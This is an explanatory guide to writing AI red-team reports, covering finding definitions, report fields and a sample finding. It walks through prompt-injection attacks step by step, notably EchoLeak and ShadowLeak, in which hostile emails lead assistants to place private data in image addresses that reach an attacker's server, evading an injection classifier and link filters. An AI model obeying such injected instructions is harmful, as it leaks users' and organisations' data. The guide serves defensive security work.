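# How to write an AI red-team report: attack path, business impact, control gap and remediation pattern

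## What an AI red-team report is for and what counts as a finding

An AI red team attacks an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find ways the system could cause harm. For example, a bank might give four of its security staff a week to try to make its customer assistant disclose one customer's balance to another. The team then writes a report, which the bank uses to decide what to fix, what to switch off and which risks to accept.

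*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Computer security borrowed the term from the military, and AI developers later took it from computer security. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the practice as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, names the targets more explicitly, including harmful or discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour.

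Red teams increasingly test agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a mailbox search or a database query. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agents as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions. For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer complaints by email. The model reads a complaint, uses one tool to look up the order in the shop's records and, if the shop's rules allow a refund, uses another to issue it through the payment system.

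Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text it is processing as an instruction. The standard example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score each CV against the job requirements, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. He has no access to the recruiter's system, but his instruction reaches the model inside a document, which makes the injection indirect. The attack can work because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's data.

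### Who reads the report, and what they decide

Engineers read a red-team report to decide what to change, so they need enough detail to reproduce the attack and locate the safeguard that failed. The system's owner reads it to decide whether the system goes live, and with which tools. In an example from *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an organisation is about to let an agent handle email, meetings and payments. Its security team must find out before deployment whether an attacker could exploit the agent, then work out how to contain similar risks in production.

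Risk managers decide how much risk the organisation will tolerate. They cannot avoid that decision for prompt injection if, as David C expects, some risk remains whatever product the organisation buys. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sorting results into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks, which suits these readers fairly well. An engineer can often ship a mitigation within days, while a structural change needs the owner's budget and an accepted risk needs someone with the authority to accept it.

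Some weaknesses also concern people outside the organisation. The shop did not train its model, and the company that did will want to know whether other customers have the same problem. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the work between developers, who still have defences against prompt injection to build, and deployers, who can isolate the agent, restrict its access and keep logs. A coordination centre such as CERT, which passes reports of software weaknesses between companies, would use the same finding to decide whom else to warn.

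Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a performance unless the organisation tracks each issue, ranks it, repairs it and checks that the repair has caused no new problem. They do not expect an organisation to address every risk its red team identifies, which is a reason to write findings so that readers can compare them and decide which, if any, to leave unaddressed.

### Findings, flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

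A finding is one documented weakness in a tested system, with evidence, a consequence and a proposed repair. Four related terms are easy to confuse with it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines all four as groundwork for a common reporting form, which its authors designed after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. The right-hand column below applies these definitions to the imaginary shop.

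| Term | Definition from Longpre and colleagues | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The agent sometimes pays refunds that the shop's rules forbid |
| Hazard | "A set of conditions that may lead to an incident"; a safety engineer's term | The agent misreads order dates and can pay without a person's approval |
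| Vulnerability | The same wording as for hazard; a security professional's term for threats to software | Text in a customer's email can trigger the refund tool |
| Incident | "A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations" | Last month the shop paid forty refunds on forged complaints |

The terms "hazard" and "vulnerability" differ only in who uses them, so a dispute over which one describes a weakness is mostly about which department should receive it. A red team can avoid that dispute by stating whether the harm needs an attacker. Longpre and colleagues take this approach in the *FLARE-AI* form, which opens with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Another opening question screens for child sexual abuse material, because merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. "Flaw" is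 their broadest term, covering issues whether or not they involve malicious intent or have caused harm so far.

A finding is a red team's written record of what it can show about a flaw in a particular system it has tested. The same flaw may lead to several findings, one for each system in which it has a different consequence. A red team working in a test environment should not cause incidents, but it may find in the logs that someone has already exploited the weakness it was investigating. The finding should then record that incident too, because the system's owner has to investigate past losses as well as fix the flaw.

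A single successful prompt is not enough to count as a finding. Aaron Brown and Mark Jaycox, who work on Google's bug bounty programme, describe in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) how staff who fail to reproduce a report cannot tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred attempts. Testing software often makes this worse. *AVISE* (2026) cites a study which concluded that most security testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event, even though outputs vary and results should therefore be aggregated.

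A red team should report how often an attack works and judge its importance by the consequence, without requiring a minimum success rate. OpenAI (2026) requires the hijacking of a user's agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time for its safety bounty. That is a reasonable filter for a company sorting submissions from the public, but it would make a poor definition of a finding. If an injected email triggers a forbidden refund in 2% of attempts, an attacker who sends the shop 500 such emails can expect ten refunds.

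A red-team report also differs from a benchmark, which runs a fixed set of attacks and measures the share that succeed. A benchmark score helps a buyer compare models under equal conditions, but it doesn't identify a particular loss to the shop or a safeguard to repair. Readers can't treat a red team's totals as a score either, because the totals may depend on the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 manual and automated red-teaming exercises and finds that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, how specifically they named a risk and what they allowed testers to do. In simulations with automated red-teamers, changing the instructions changed both the attacks attempted and the harms found. On that evidence, a report with twelve findings doesn't necessarily describe a worse system than a report with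 four, since the two teams may have had different instructions. Each report should therefore include the instructions its testers received.

### Three hard cases

Bug bounty rules give the most detailed public definitions of what counts as a finding and what doesn't, but they only define which reports a company will pay outsiders for. A client who commissions a red team wants to know what could go wrong, so a red team that adopted a bounty's exclusions would leave out things the client needs.

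A system prompt is the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation to set the model's role. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems does not count extracting this text as a vulnerability, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists such leaks among the submissions that typically earn nothing. Google (2023) accepted prompt extraction only when the extracted text contained sensitive information. Google's older criterion works better for a red-team report, because developers do not always assume that anyone can read the prompt. Those who do assume it, as Microsoft's rule encourages, will not put a secret there. Revealing a prompt that contains only advice on tone does little harm and needs only a line in an appendix, but if the prompt contains a supplier's password, the team has a finding. The weakness to record is the password's presence in the prompt, and the repair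 is to move it out, which is far easier than teaching the model to keep it secret.

An injection that affects only the person who typed it is harder to classify. A report to a system's owner should test whether the injection gives that person any data, money or authority he did not already have. This is a better test for such a report than the Microsoft bounty's rule, which is meant to protect Microsoft's customers and excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on users other than the attacker. Brown and Jaycox give similar grounds for Google's exclusion of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Jailbreaks usually affect the user's own session, which makes the harm difficult to assess, and the number of possible jailbreaks for a model may be infinite. This reasoning is persuasive for a chatbot without tools, but it fails for the shop's agent. A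 customer who talks the agent into a refund he is not due harms no other user, but the shop loses money, and a report to the owner has to cover the owner's losses too.

Practice varies most on harmful text produced without an attacker. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent how to use two cleaning products together, and following the answer would produce a toxic gas. Microsoft classifies content issues like this as in or out of scope, without a severity rating, and has researchers submit them under a separate heading. According to SecurityWeek's report on its AI reward programme, Google sends content issues to reporting functions inside its products. Both companies keep such cases out of the security bounty, but neither dismisses them. The definition of a flaw by Longpre and colleagues includes them, as does the NTIA definition of red-teaming. NIST goes beyond text, listing among the risks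 of agents that an uncompromised model may still threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of data and systems.

The cleaning advice should therefore count as a finding, and the report should record the ordinary conditions that produce it instead of an attacker's steps. The policy it violates is still open to dispute. "Implicit policy" can stretch to cover almost anything a tester dislikes, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is reportable involves normative choices. The owner and the red team can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing before the test on what the system must never do.

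### Where a penetration-test report stops being a good model

The obvious template for an AI red-team report is the report from a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on a network or a piece of software. A penetration test report can often state a weakness as a fact about a version, such as that one release accepts a particular input and the next does not. This is rarely possible with AI systems. Longpre and colleagues note that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. The same request may produce different responses even when the model and configuration are held constant, so a finding has to describe a tendency.

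The model can also change without the owner's knowledge. Most organisations use it through a provider's service, where users may be unable to tell which version they are using. Brown and Jaycox report that an issue can disappear and return as the provider adjusts the model, and that closely related models respond differently to the same query. A finding therefore needs a date and the most exact model version the team can get. If an attack stops working, that is weak evidence of a fix.

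Consequences also vary more. An injection that produces a misleading summary in a tool that only summarises email causes a payment in the shop's agent. David C rates the impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the connected tools. Context matters in ordinary penetration testing too, but testers there can usually start from a published rating for the known weakness, whereas a rating for an injection means little unless it accounts for the tools.

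David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which a database executes an attacker's input as a command. Programmers can remove the underlying flaw in SQL injection by using queries that keep commands and data apart. If David C is right, the team should avoid calling most prompt injection findings "fixed" and instead state what the repair prevents and what risk remains.

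These differences make reports harder to write, but the reports can still be useful. Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year of its programme, and about one in six led the product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox describe that rate as similar to the one in Google's wider bounty programme. However, Google had kept the scope narrow and excluded jailbreaks.

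### Testing the model and testing the system

If consequences depend so heavily on what surrounds the model, testing the model alone will miss a good deal, as Majumdar and colleagues argue. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which probes the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system through seven stages from the first idea to retirement. They think current practice has concentrated on the model and neglected the rest of the system. A team that sees only prompts and answers will find few of the failures that begin in the choice of data, the connection between the model and an older system, monitoring of the wrong quantity, or the way people come to rely on the product.

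Early public exercises show the narrower approach. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, thousands of attendees tried to make eight language models misbehave by prompting them. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports the view that this is more like stress testing than red teaming as security professionals know it. It adds that an attacker might instead steal the model or extract data through a connected plug-in.

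Agents greatly strengthen the argument for system testing. An agent can answer politely while sending data out through a tool call, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that such an agent passes a test for harmful text but fails one for harmful action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that actions that look benign alone may be harmful in combination. The shop's agent might look up an order, update the customer's bank details and issue a refund, all legitimate everyday tasks. Only someone testing the full sequence would notice that the new bank details came from a stranger's email.

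The macro-level programme still covers more than a red-team report can. Majumdar and colleagues want the team to ask, at the inception stage, whether the problem needs AI at all. That is a sensible question for a planning meeting, but with no system to test yet, the team has no evidence for a finding. They argue from systems theory and the history of security testing, not from an experiment comparing the two approaches, and they concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to systems with probabilistic behaviour.

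They also want to keep model testing, which they regard as complementary because weaknesses found in the model should prompt a fresh look at the system, and knowledge of the deployment should guide what testers try on the model. One report entry can cover both levels. It can give the model result, "The model follows instructions contained in emails," and then the system result, "Anyone who can email the shop can obtain a refund of up to $200 without a person's approval." The shop can do little about the first because it can't retrain the model, but it could lower the refund limit the same afternoon.

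## The fields of a finding, with a sample record

AI red teams have no agreed format for a finding. The closest public examples are the forms that outsiders use to report flaws in AI products. Before designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, public agencies and incident databases. The forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, four of them required. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields. The form used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has between 18 and 20 required fields, depending on earlier answers.

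The number of fields in a system is a poor guide to how many kinds of information it covers. Longpre and colleagues counted 11 kinds in OpenAI's seven fields and 19 in MITRE's 53. The highest count among the 12 systems was 21, for an OECD framework with only 29 fields.

The most serious omission is detail about the model. Developers explained that Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, has optional modes such as extended thinking, and is available through a website, an API (a connection for other software) or a product such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, since local laws differ. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although the people who handle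 reports called this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

### Short forms and useful ones

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and the bug bounty company HackerOne. Security researchers tested prototypes of the form by reporting flaws they had found. They wanted few required fields and warned that a long form would put people off reporting. The people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw, rank it and pass it to the right team.

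The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory: the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time. Optional fields cover session identifiers (which let a developer find the relevant logs), steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical measures, the people affected, the policy violated, evidence files and whether the flaw is public. The reporter's answers to the opening questions about harm and intent determine which later fields appear.

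Some changes made after the consultation would also improve a red-team report. Longpre and colleagues moved the impact categories ahead of the detailed description so that reporters would think about the harm while describing the flaw. They also split severity into harm to individuals and harm to society, because a fault such as flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but be severe across many. Academic researchers suggested recording the desired behaviour beside the observed behaviour, which helps when the owner disputes that anything went wrong.

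Leaving so much optional has a drawback, which shows in the sample record that Longpre and colleagues print to illustrate their file format. The reporter describes extracting part of the weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the system field lists a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The record also lacks a dated model version and a count of attempts, so an engineer who received it would have to write back before starting work. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or speeds up repairs, so the case for its particular balance rests on what the experts said they wanted.

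### Three other structures

A red team inside a company faces a different problem from an outsider filling in a web form, and Microsoft's has published its solution. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe an ontology, or set of linked categories, that they developed from testing over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. It has five main parts:

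- the system under test
- the actor whom the testers imitate
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps
- the weakness that makes the attack possible
- the impact

Their worked example is an assistant that summarises email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message with hidden instructions (the technique). The assistant fails to separate instructions from data (the weakness) and shows the user a malicious link. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

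The actor category is the most useful part to copy, because Microsoft's testers imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident as well as attackers. The record of the imaginary shop's agent giving dangerous cleaning advice would therefore fit with an ordinary user as the actor. Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise planning a test from the impact backwards, which matches the order FLARE-AI's designers chose.

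The published case studies give less detail about the test conditions. In one, a model that reads images usually refused harmful requests in plain text but "often complied" when the same instructions appeared in a picture. The record lists the system as "Vision language model (VLM)" and the weakness as "Insufficient VLM safety training". Microsoft may keep versions and counts in its internal records, but a team that copied the public format would not record them. The format also has no entry for a proposed fix. The ontology's diagram includes mitigations, but Microsoft's product teams design them and have the staff to do so. A small company that hires a red team may have nobody to do that work.

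The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, an open-source community that publishes security guidance, says each finding should document the test case, the evidence, an assessment of the impact and specific recommendations for repair. It suggests four severity levels, from low to critical. This advice is sensible but very general. Elsewhere, the guide tells testers to try each hostile prompt multiple times, because one that fails at first may succeed later, but it doesn't include the number of attempts in its list of what a finding should contain.

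The most formal structure is the JSON schema in version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring weaknesses in agents. Software can check each entry against the schema, which requires 19 values per weakness: an identifier; one of ten risk categories; a rating and its code on CVSS (the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities); ten factors set to 0, 0.5 or 1; two multipliers (for the threat and existing mitigation); and three calculated results. The title, the description and the system's version are optional. The schema has no dedicated field for evidence, trials, attack steps or a proposed repair.

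Software would therefore accept a record that rates a weakness at 8.7 and identifies it only by a broad category such as "Agentic AI Tool Misuse". Several of the ten factors cover relevant subjects, including tools, memory and autonomy, but an engineer can't tell from a value of 1.0 for tools which tool to disconnect. The schema is meant to make scores consistent and portable between programs. A red team that needs such a score can attach the AIVSS record to a finding but can't use it in place of one.

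| Information | Bullwinkel and colleagues | OWASP, red-teaming guide | OWASP, AIVSS schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | System | Within the test case | Name; version optional |
| Attacker or user | Actor | No separate entry | Partly, in the CVSS code |
| Attack steps | Tactics, techniques and procedures | Test case | Optional description |
| Cause | Weakness | No separate entry | One of ten risk categories |
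| Evidence | None | Evidence collected | None |
| Number of trials | None | None | None |
| Consequence | Impact | Impact assessment | Scores only |
| Severity | None | Four suggested levels | Score; named level optional |
| Repair | Left to product teams | Specific recommendations | A multiplier for existing mitigation |

### A minimum set of fields

Even combined, the three structures leave out the number of trials and most of the system's configuration. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises teams to report observed reproduction rates along with the steps, and to test with the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. Nobody can check that the test setup matched the live system unless the finding records these details.

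The minimum set has twenty fields, each included because some reader would make a bad decision without it. The first is an identifier and title, which readers need to connect a later retest to the original problem. The second gives the test dates and a contact, so an investigator knows which logs to retrieve before the company deletes them. The third gives the system and environment, so the owner knows whether the team attacked the live product or a copy before switching anything off.

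The next six describe the AI system's configuration:

- **Model version.** The owner can't tell whether an update from the provider calls for a new test, or which of the company's other products use the same model.
- **Access channel.** A provider's own chat website may have filters that its API lacks. An engineer who tries the attack on the website could wrongly dismiss the finding.
- **System instructions.** If someone rewrites these between the test and the retest, the team can't tell whether the repair or the new wording stopped the attack.
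- **Connected tools.** The owner doesn't know what to disconnect in an emergency.
- **Permissions.** A tool that opens one customer's record and a tool that opens every customer's record may have the same name. The difference decides how many people the company might have to warn.
- **Memory state.** Some assistants keep text from earlier conversations. If the hostile text is in memory, deleting the email that carried it won't end the attack, and an engineer who doesn't know this will close the finding too early.

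A finding records the attacker's starting position, such as a stranger with an email account or an employee with a password, so the owner knows who could carry out the attack and whether restricting access would help. The attack path shows engineers where they could interrupt it. Stating the expected behaviour settles, or at least exposes, any disagreement about whether the system has broken a rule. Engineers also need the evidence, including session identifiers, to check that the testers have interpreted the result correctly.

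The last field in this group records the number of trials, the number of successes and the definition of success. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. An engineer who changes a setting and repeats the attack once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, even if the change did nothing. If the finding gives the success rate, the engineer can tell that one failure is weak evidence that the change worked.

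Three fields deal with consequences. The system's owner weighs business impact against the cost of a repair or a delayed launch. Known use and disclosure records whether anyone has already exploited the weakness and whether it is public, which determines whether the company should start an incident investigation today. Severity determines where the finding goes in the queue with all the others, and it has its own field because the people who manage the queue may not read the rest.

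The last three fields cover how the finding will be fixed. The control gap identifies the safeguard that failed, and therefore the team that has to act. The proposed repair should include the risk that would remain, since someone with authority has to accept that risk. Recording an owner, a status and a condition for the retest keeps the finding from staying open because each department thinks another is handling it.

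Twenty fields is the most that CISA's form ever requires, and the researchers who advised on FLARE-AI would probably call it too many. Their objection is weaker here because a commissioned red team is paid to finish the form, while a volunteer can abandon it. The system and its configuration also stay the same across most findings from one test, so the team can describe them once and note any exceptions. For a volunteer's report, six compulsory fields with optional detail is a better design.

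The minimum leaves out one popular field, the classification, because the owner can decide what to repair without it. The classification is a category from a published list, and it helps compliance staff more than engineers. Gautam's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* describes how HackerOne, which sells red-teaming services, matches each accepted finding to OWASP's lists, MITRE ATLAS and a NIST risk framework so that compliance teams don't have to do it by hand in spreadsheets.

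Teams that do classify findings should give the list's edition and the category's name as well as its number. OWASP (2026) updated its ranking of the ten main risks for language model applications, and excessive agency, the risk from giving a model too much power to act, is now third. In an older report, "number three" could refer to a different risk.

OWASP's testing guidance also treats gaps in coverage as findings. The report should list what the team did not test, but that list fits better in the scope description. A finding for an untested tool would be mostly blank, because there is no attack path, evidence or control gap to record.

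### A complete finding

This example uses an invented support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up customer records and drafts replies for staff to approve. Staff see each draft in a preview that loads images from any web address.

The preview matters because a browser loads an image by sending the image's full address to the server that hosts it. If the address includes someone's phone number, whoever runs that server receives the number, even if the image doesn't exist.

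| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and title | SA-07: An email to support can send another customer's details to an outside server |
| Dates and contact | 9–11 November 2026; red-team lead |
| System and environment | Support assistant 3.2, in a test copy of the live system with 50 invented customers |
| Model version | Provider's snapshot dated 14 September 2026, the same as in the live system |
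| Access channel | Provider's API, through the company's support console |
| System instructions | Version 12, the same as in the live system; full text in restricted attachment A |
| Connected tools | Email reader, customer-record lookup, reply drafter; no tool for sending email |
| Permissions | The lookup tool can open any customer's record. Staff must approve a reply before it goes out, but the preview loads outside images before approval |
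| Memory state | Off; every trial began in a new session |
| Attacker | Anyone who can email support and knows another customer's email address; no account or password necessary |
| Attack path | (1) The attacker emails support. (2) The assistant treats text in the email as an instruction. (3) It looks up the other customer. (4) It puts that customer's home address and phone number into an image address in the draft. (5) A staff member opens the preview, which sends the data to the attacker's server |
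| Expected behaviour | The assistant opens only the sender's record, and previews send no customer data outside the company |
| Trials | 14 successes in 20 trials with the same email. Success means that the other customer's details reached the testers' server |
| Evidence | Session identifiers, server logs and screen recordings for all 20 trials, in restricted attachment B |
| Business impact | Strangers could obtain customers' home addresses and phone numbers. The company could face complaints, the cost of notifying customers and regulatory action |
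| Known use and disclosure | No sign of use in 90 days of live logs; not public |
| Severity | High, on the company's four-level scale |
| Control gap | The preview accepts images from any address, and the lookup tool accepts requests for any customer |
| Proposed repair | Block outside images in previews immediately, then limit the lookup tool to the sender's record. Remaining risk: a hostile email could still distort a draft reply |
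| Owner, status and retest | Support platform team; open; repeat this attack and its variants after each change |
| Classification (optional) | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition: prompt injection (1) and sensitive information disclosure (2) |

The category numbers follow the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The trials entry gives the raw count because a 70% rate from 20 trials is only a rough estimate. The text of the hostile email is in a restricted attachment, so managers can circulate the record without giving every reader a working attack.

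### The same finding for other readers

An executive who has to approve the repair needs only a few of these entries. Three sentences are enough:

> A stranger who emails our support address can get a customer's home address and phone number when a staff member previews the assistant's reply. The attack worked in 14 of 20 tests on invented customers, and we found no sign in 90 days of logs that anyone has used it on real ones. We recommend blocking outside images in previews today and approving the engineering work to limit which customer records the assistant can open.

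The summary omits prompt injection because the term would need explaining and wouldn't change the decision. It keeps the trial count because an executive is likely to ask whether the problem is real or theoretical. It also keeps the staff member's part in the attack. Without that detail, an executive might propose that staff check drafts more carefully, which would not help because the data leaves as soon as they open the preview.

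What the company removes from a copy for outsiders depends on the recipient. Similarly, FLARE-AI, as Longpre and colleagues designed it, gives incident databases public information and developers full technical details. In this example, the model's provider should get the hostile email, the model version, the access channel, the session identifiers for the provider's service and the trial results. It doesn't need the company's impact assessment, staff names or recordings of the support console. The company could also withhold its system instructions, unless the provider can't reproduce the attack without them.

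Before sharing a copy with customers or the public, the company should also remove the hostile email, the detailed attack path, the system instructions, the tool permissions, both attachments and all internal names. It should search the free text for personal data too, because a tester may have pasted a real customer's name into a description. FLARE-AI's design includes an automatic scan for this purpose.

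Even a short description would be dangerous before the repair. Anyone who reads that the preview loads outside images has most of what an attack requires. The public copy should therefore wait until the retest succeeds, and might then read:

> In November 2026 our testers found that a hostile email could cause our support assistant to disclose another customer's contact details. The attack worked in 14 of 20 tests on invented customers. We have since blocked the route the data left by and repeated the tests. We found no sign of earlier misuse in the 90 days of logs we examined.

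Some companies release far less. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for one of its AI sales products attests to the tests performed and their scope but gives no details of vulnerabilities or findings. It refers readers to a separate third-party report for an assessment of how the company manages vulnerabilities. Proof that testing took place may satisfy a prospective buyer, but a customer whose address a stranger could have accessed would learn nothing from such a document, and neither would another company with the same flaw in its previews.

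Any copy that describes the finding should keep the date, the trial count and the limits of the log search, whatever else the company removes. Cutting "in the 90 days of logs we examined" would turn the result of a limited search into a general assurance.

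## The attack path: from untrusted input to harmful effect

An attack path is the ordered list of steps from something the attacker controls to the harmful effect, with the conditions each step needs. The harm happens only if every step works. The support-assistant finding gives its attack path in five short sentences.

A full record has five entries for each step. The first is who controls the input. In the imaginary shop's case, a stranger writes the complaint and the shop writes the refund rules. The second is the trust boundary crossed, meaning a point where data or authority passes between parties that should not fully trust each other, such as where the stranger's email reaches the model. The third is whose authority the step uses. The stranger can't issue a refund but the agent can, so the attack uses the agent's permission. The fourth is what must already be true, for example that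 the order exists and the amount is below the limit for automatic payment. The fifth is the evidence that the step happened, such as a log entry for the call to the refund tool.

The team should mark any step it has no evidence for as a guess. A tester who sees the refund arrive can be sure of the first and last steps, but may only be assuming that the agent looked up the order in between. If it didn't, fixing the lookup tool won't stop the attack.

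### Techniques, prompts and root causes

Prompt injection is a technique, a general method that attackers can use on many systems. It is not an attack path, because the shop can't tell from the name alone where the hostile text came in or how the money went out. A prompt is the exact text of one attempt. Testers need to keep it so others can repeat the attack, but an attacker can reword it in a minute.

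A root cause is the reason a step was possible. For prompt injection, one root cause is that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Dozens of paths can share the same root cause, and a path often has several, some of them unrelated to AI.

Testers who reword the complaint and still get a refund have found a new prompt for the same attack path. The path changes if they move the hostile text from an email to a product review that the agent also reads, because the text then crosses a different boundary. A filter on incoming email would stop the first attack but not the second.

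### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak is a useful public example because the researchers who found it published every step. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June.

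*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email, which has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search selects the email as relevant. The researchers made selection more likely by writing a long email that touched on many office topics. Microsoft's classifier for keeping prompt injections away from the model missed this one because the researchers had addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

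The email is now in the model's context (the text it works from), alongside the company's own data. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed some ways of writing them.

When the answer appeared, the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image. The page's security policy allowed images only from approved domains, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The service fetched the outside address, and the data reached the attacker's server as part of that address.

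| Step | Who controls the input | Boundary crossed | Authority used | What must already be true | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email arrives | Attacker | Outside world to employee's mailbox | None; anyone can send email | Attacker knows an employee's address | Mail server log |
| 2. Copilot retrieves the email | Employee asks the question; attacker wrote one of the results | Mailbox to model's context | Employee's right to read mail and files | Question matches the email; classifier misses it | List of sources retrieved |
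| 3. Model puts internal data into an image address | Attacker, through the email | Outside text to internal data | Employee's read access, exercised by Copilot | Context holds sensitive data; link filter misses the address | Stored answer in its raw form |
| 4. Browser loads the image | Attacker, through the answer | Model output to network request | Employee's browser session | Address belongs to an approved domain | Browser or network log |
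| 5. Teams service fetches the outside address | Attacker, through the request | Microsoft's services to attacker's server | Teams service's place on the approved list | Service will fetch an attacker's address | Teams service log; receiving server's log |

The third step is the unusual one. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. The employee was allowed to read all the data involved, and Copilot was allowed to read it for him, so a log of file access would look normal. The violation is that an untrusted source directed the access, so the record needs separate entries for input and authority.

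The table also qualifies the description of EchoLeak as "zero-click". The employee doesn't have to click on anything but does have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, explicitly assumes that the victim asks Copilot for something at least occasionally. A finding that recorded "no user action" without this condition would lead the owner to count employees who never open the assistant among those at risk.

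Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack. Their table of which defences would stop which steps is therefore based on reasoning, although one passage refers to "our tests". They also leave open whether the last request reaches the attacker from Microsoft's servers or from the employee's own internet address, which determines which company holds the evidence.

In a similar attack, ShadowLeak, a hostile email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in every repeated test. The paper also points out that the request left from the service's side, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring on company devices.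 An owner who searched only his own logs might find no trace of the attack and conclude that nothing had happened. The evidence entry should therefore name both the log and the party that keeps it.

Microsoft's official description of EchoLeak is much shorter. The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces its single sentence, which describes "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The entry assigns one weakness category, injection. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and that there was no evidence of malicious use. The description was adequate for Microsoft's customers, who had nothing to install, but a company building its own email assistant couldn't learn from that sentence to check its image loading.

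### Attack trees and the branch left open

An attack path describes one route, but attackers usually have several. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. The attacker needs only one branch under an OR node but every branch under an AND node.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. That is an AND node. Ravia's team found three versions of the last part, which form an OR node beneath it:

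- **Goal: internal data reaches an outside server (AND)**
  - Hostile text enters the model's context
  - The context also holds internal data
  - The data has a way out (OR)
    - The employee clicks a link in the answer
    - The browser loads an image through SharePoint, after the employee has accepted an invitation to the attacker's site
    - The browser loads an image through Teams, with no further action by the employee

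If Microsoft had closed only the Teams route, the attacker could still have reached the goal, but the employee would have had to click a link or accept an invitation. Keeping outside email out of any answer that draws on internal files would have done more, because all three routes depend on combining the two.

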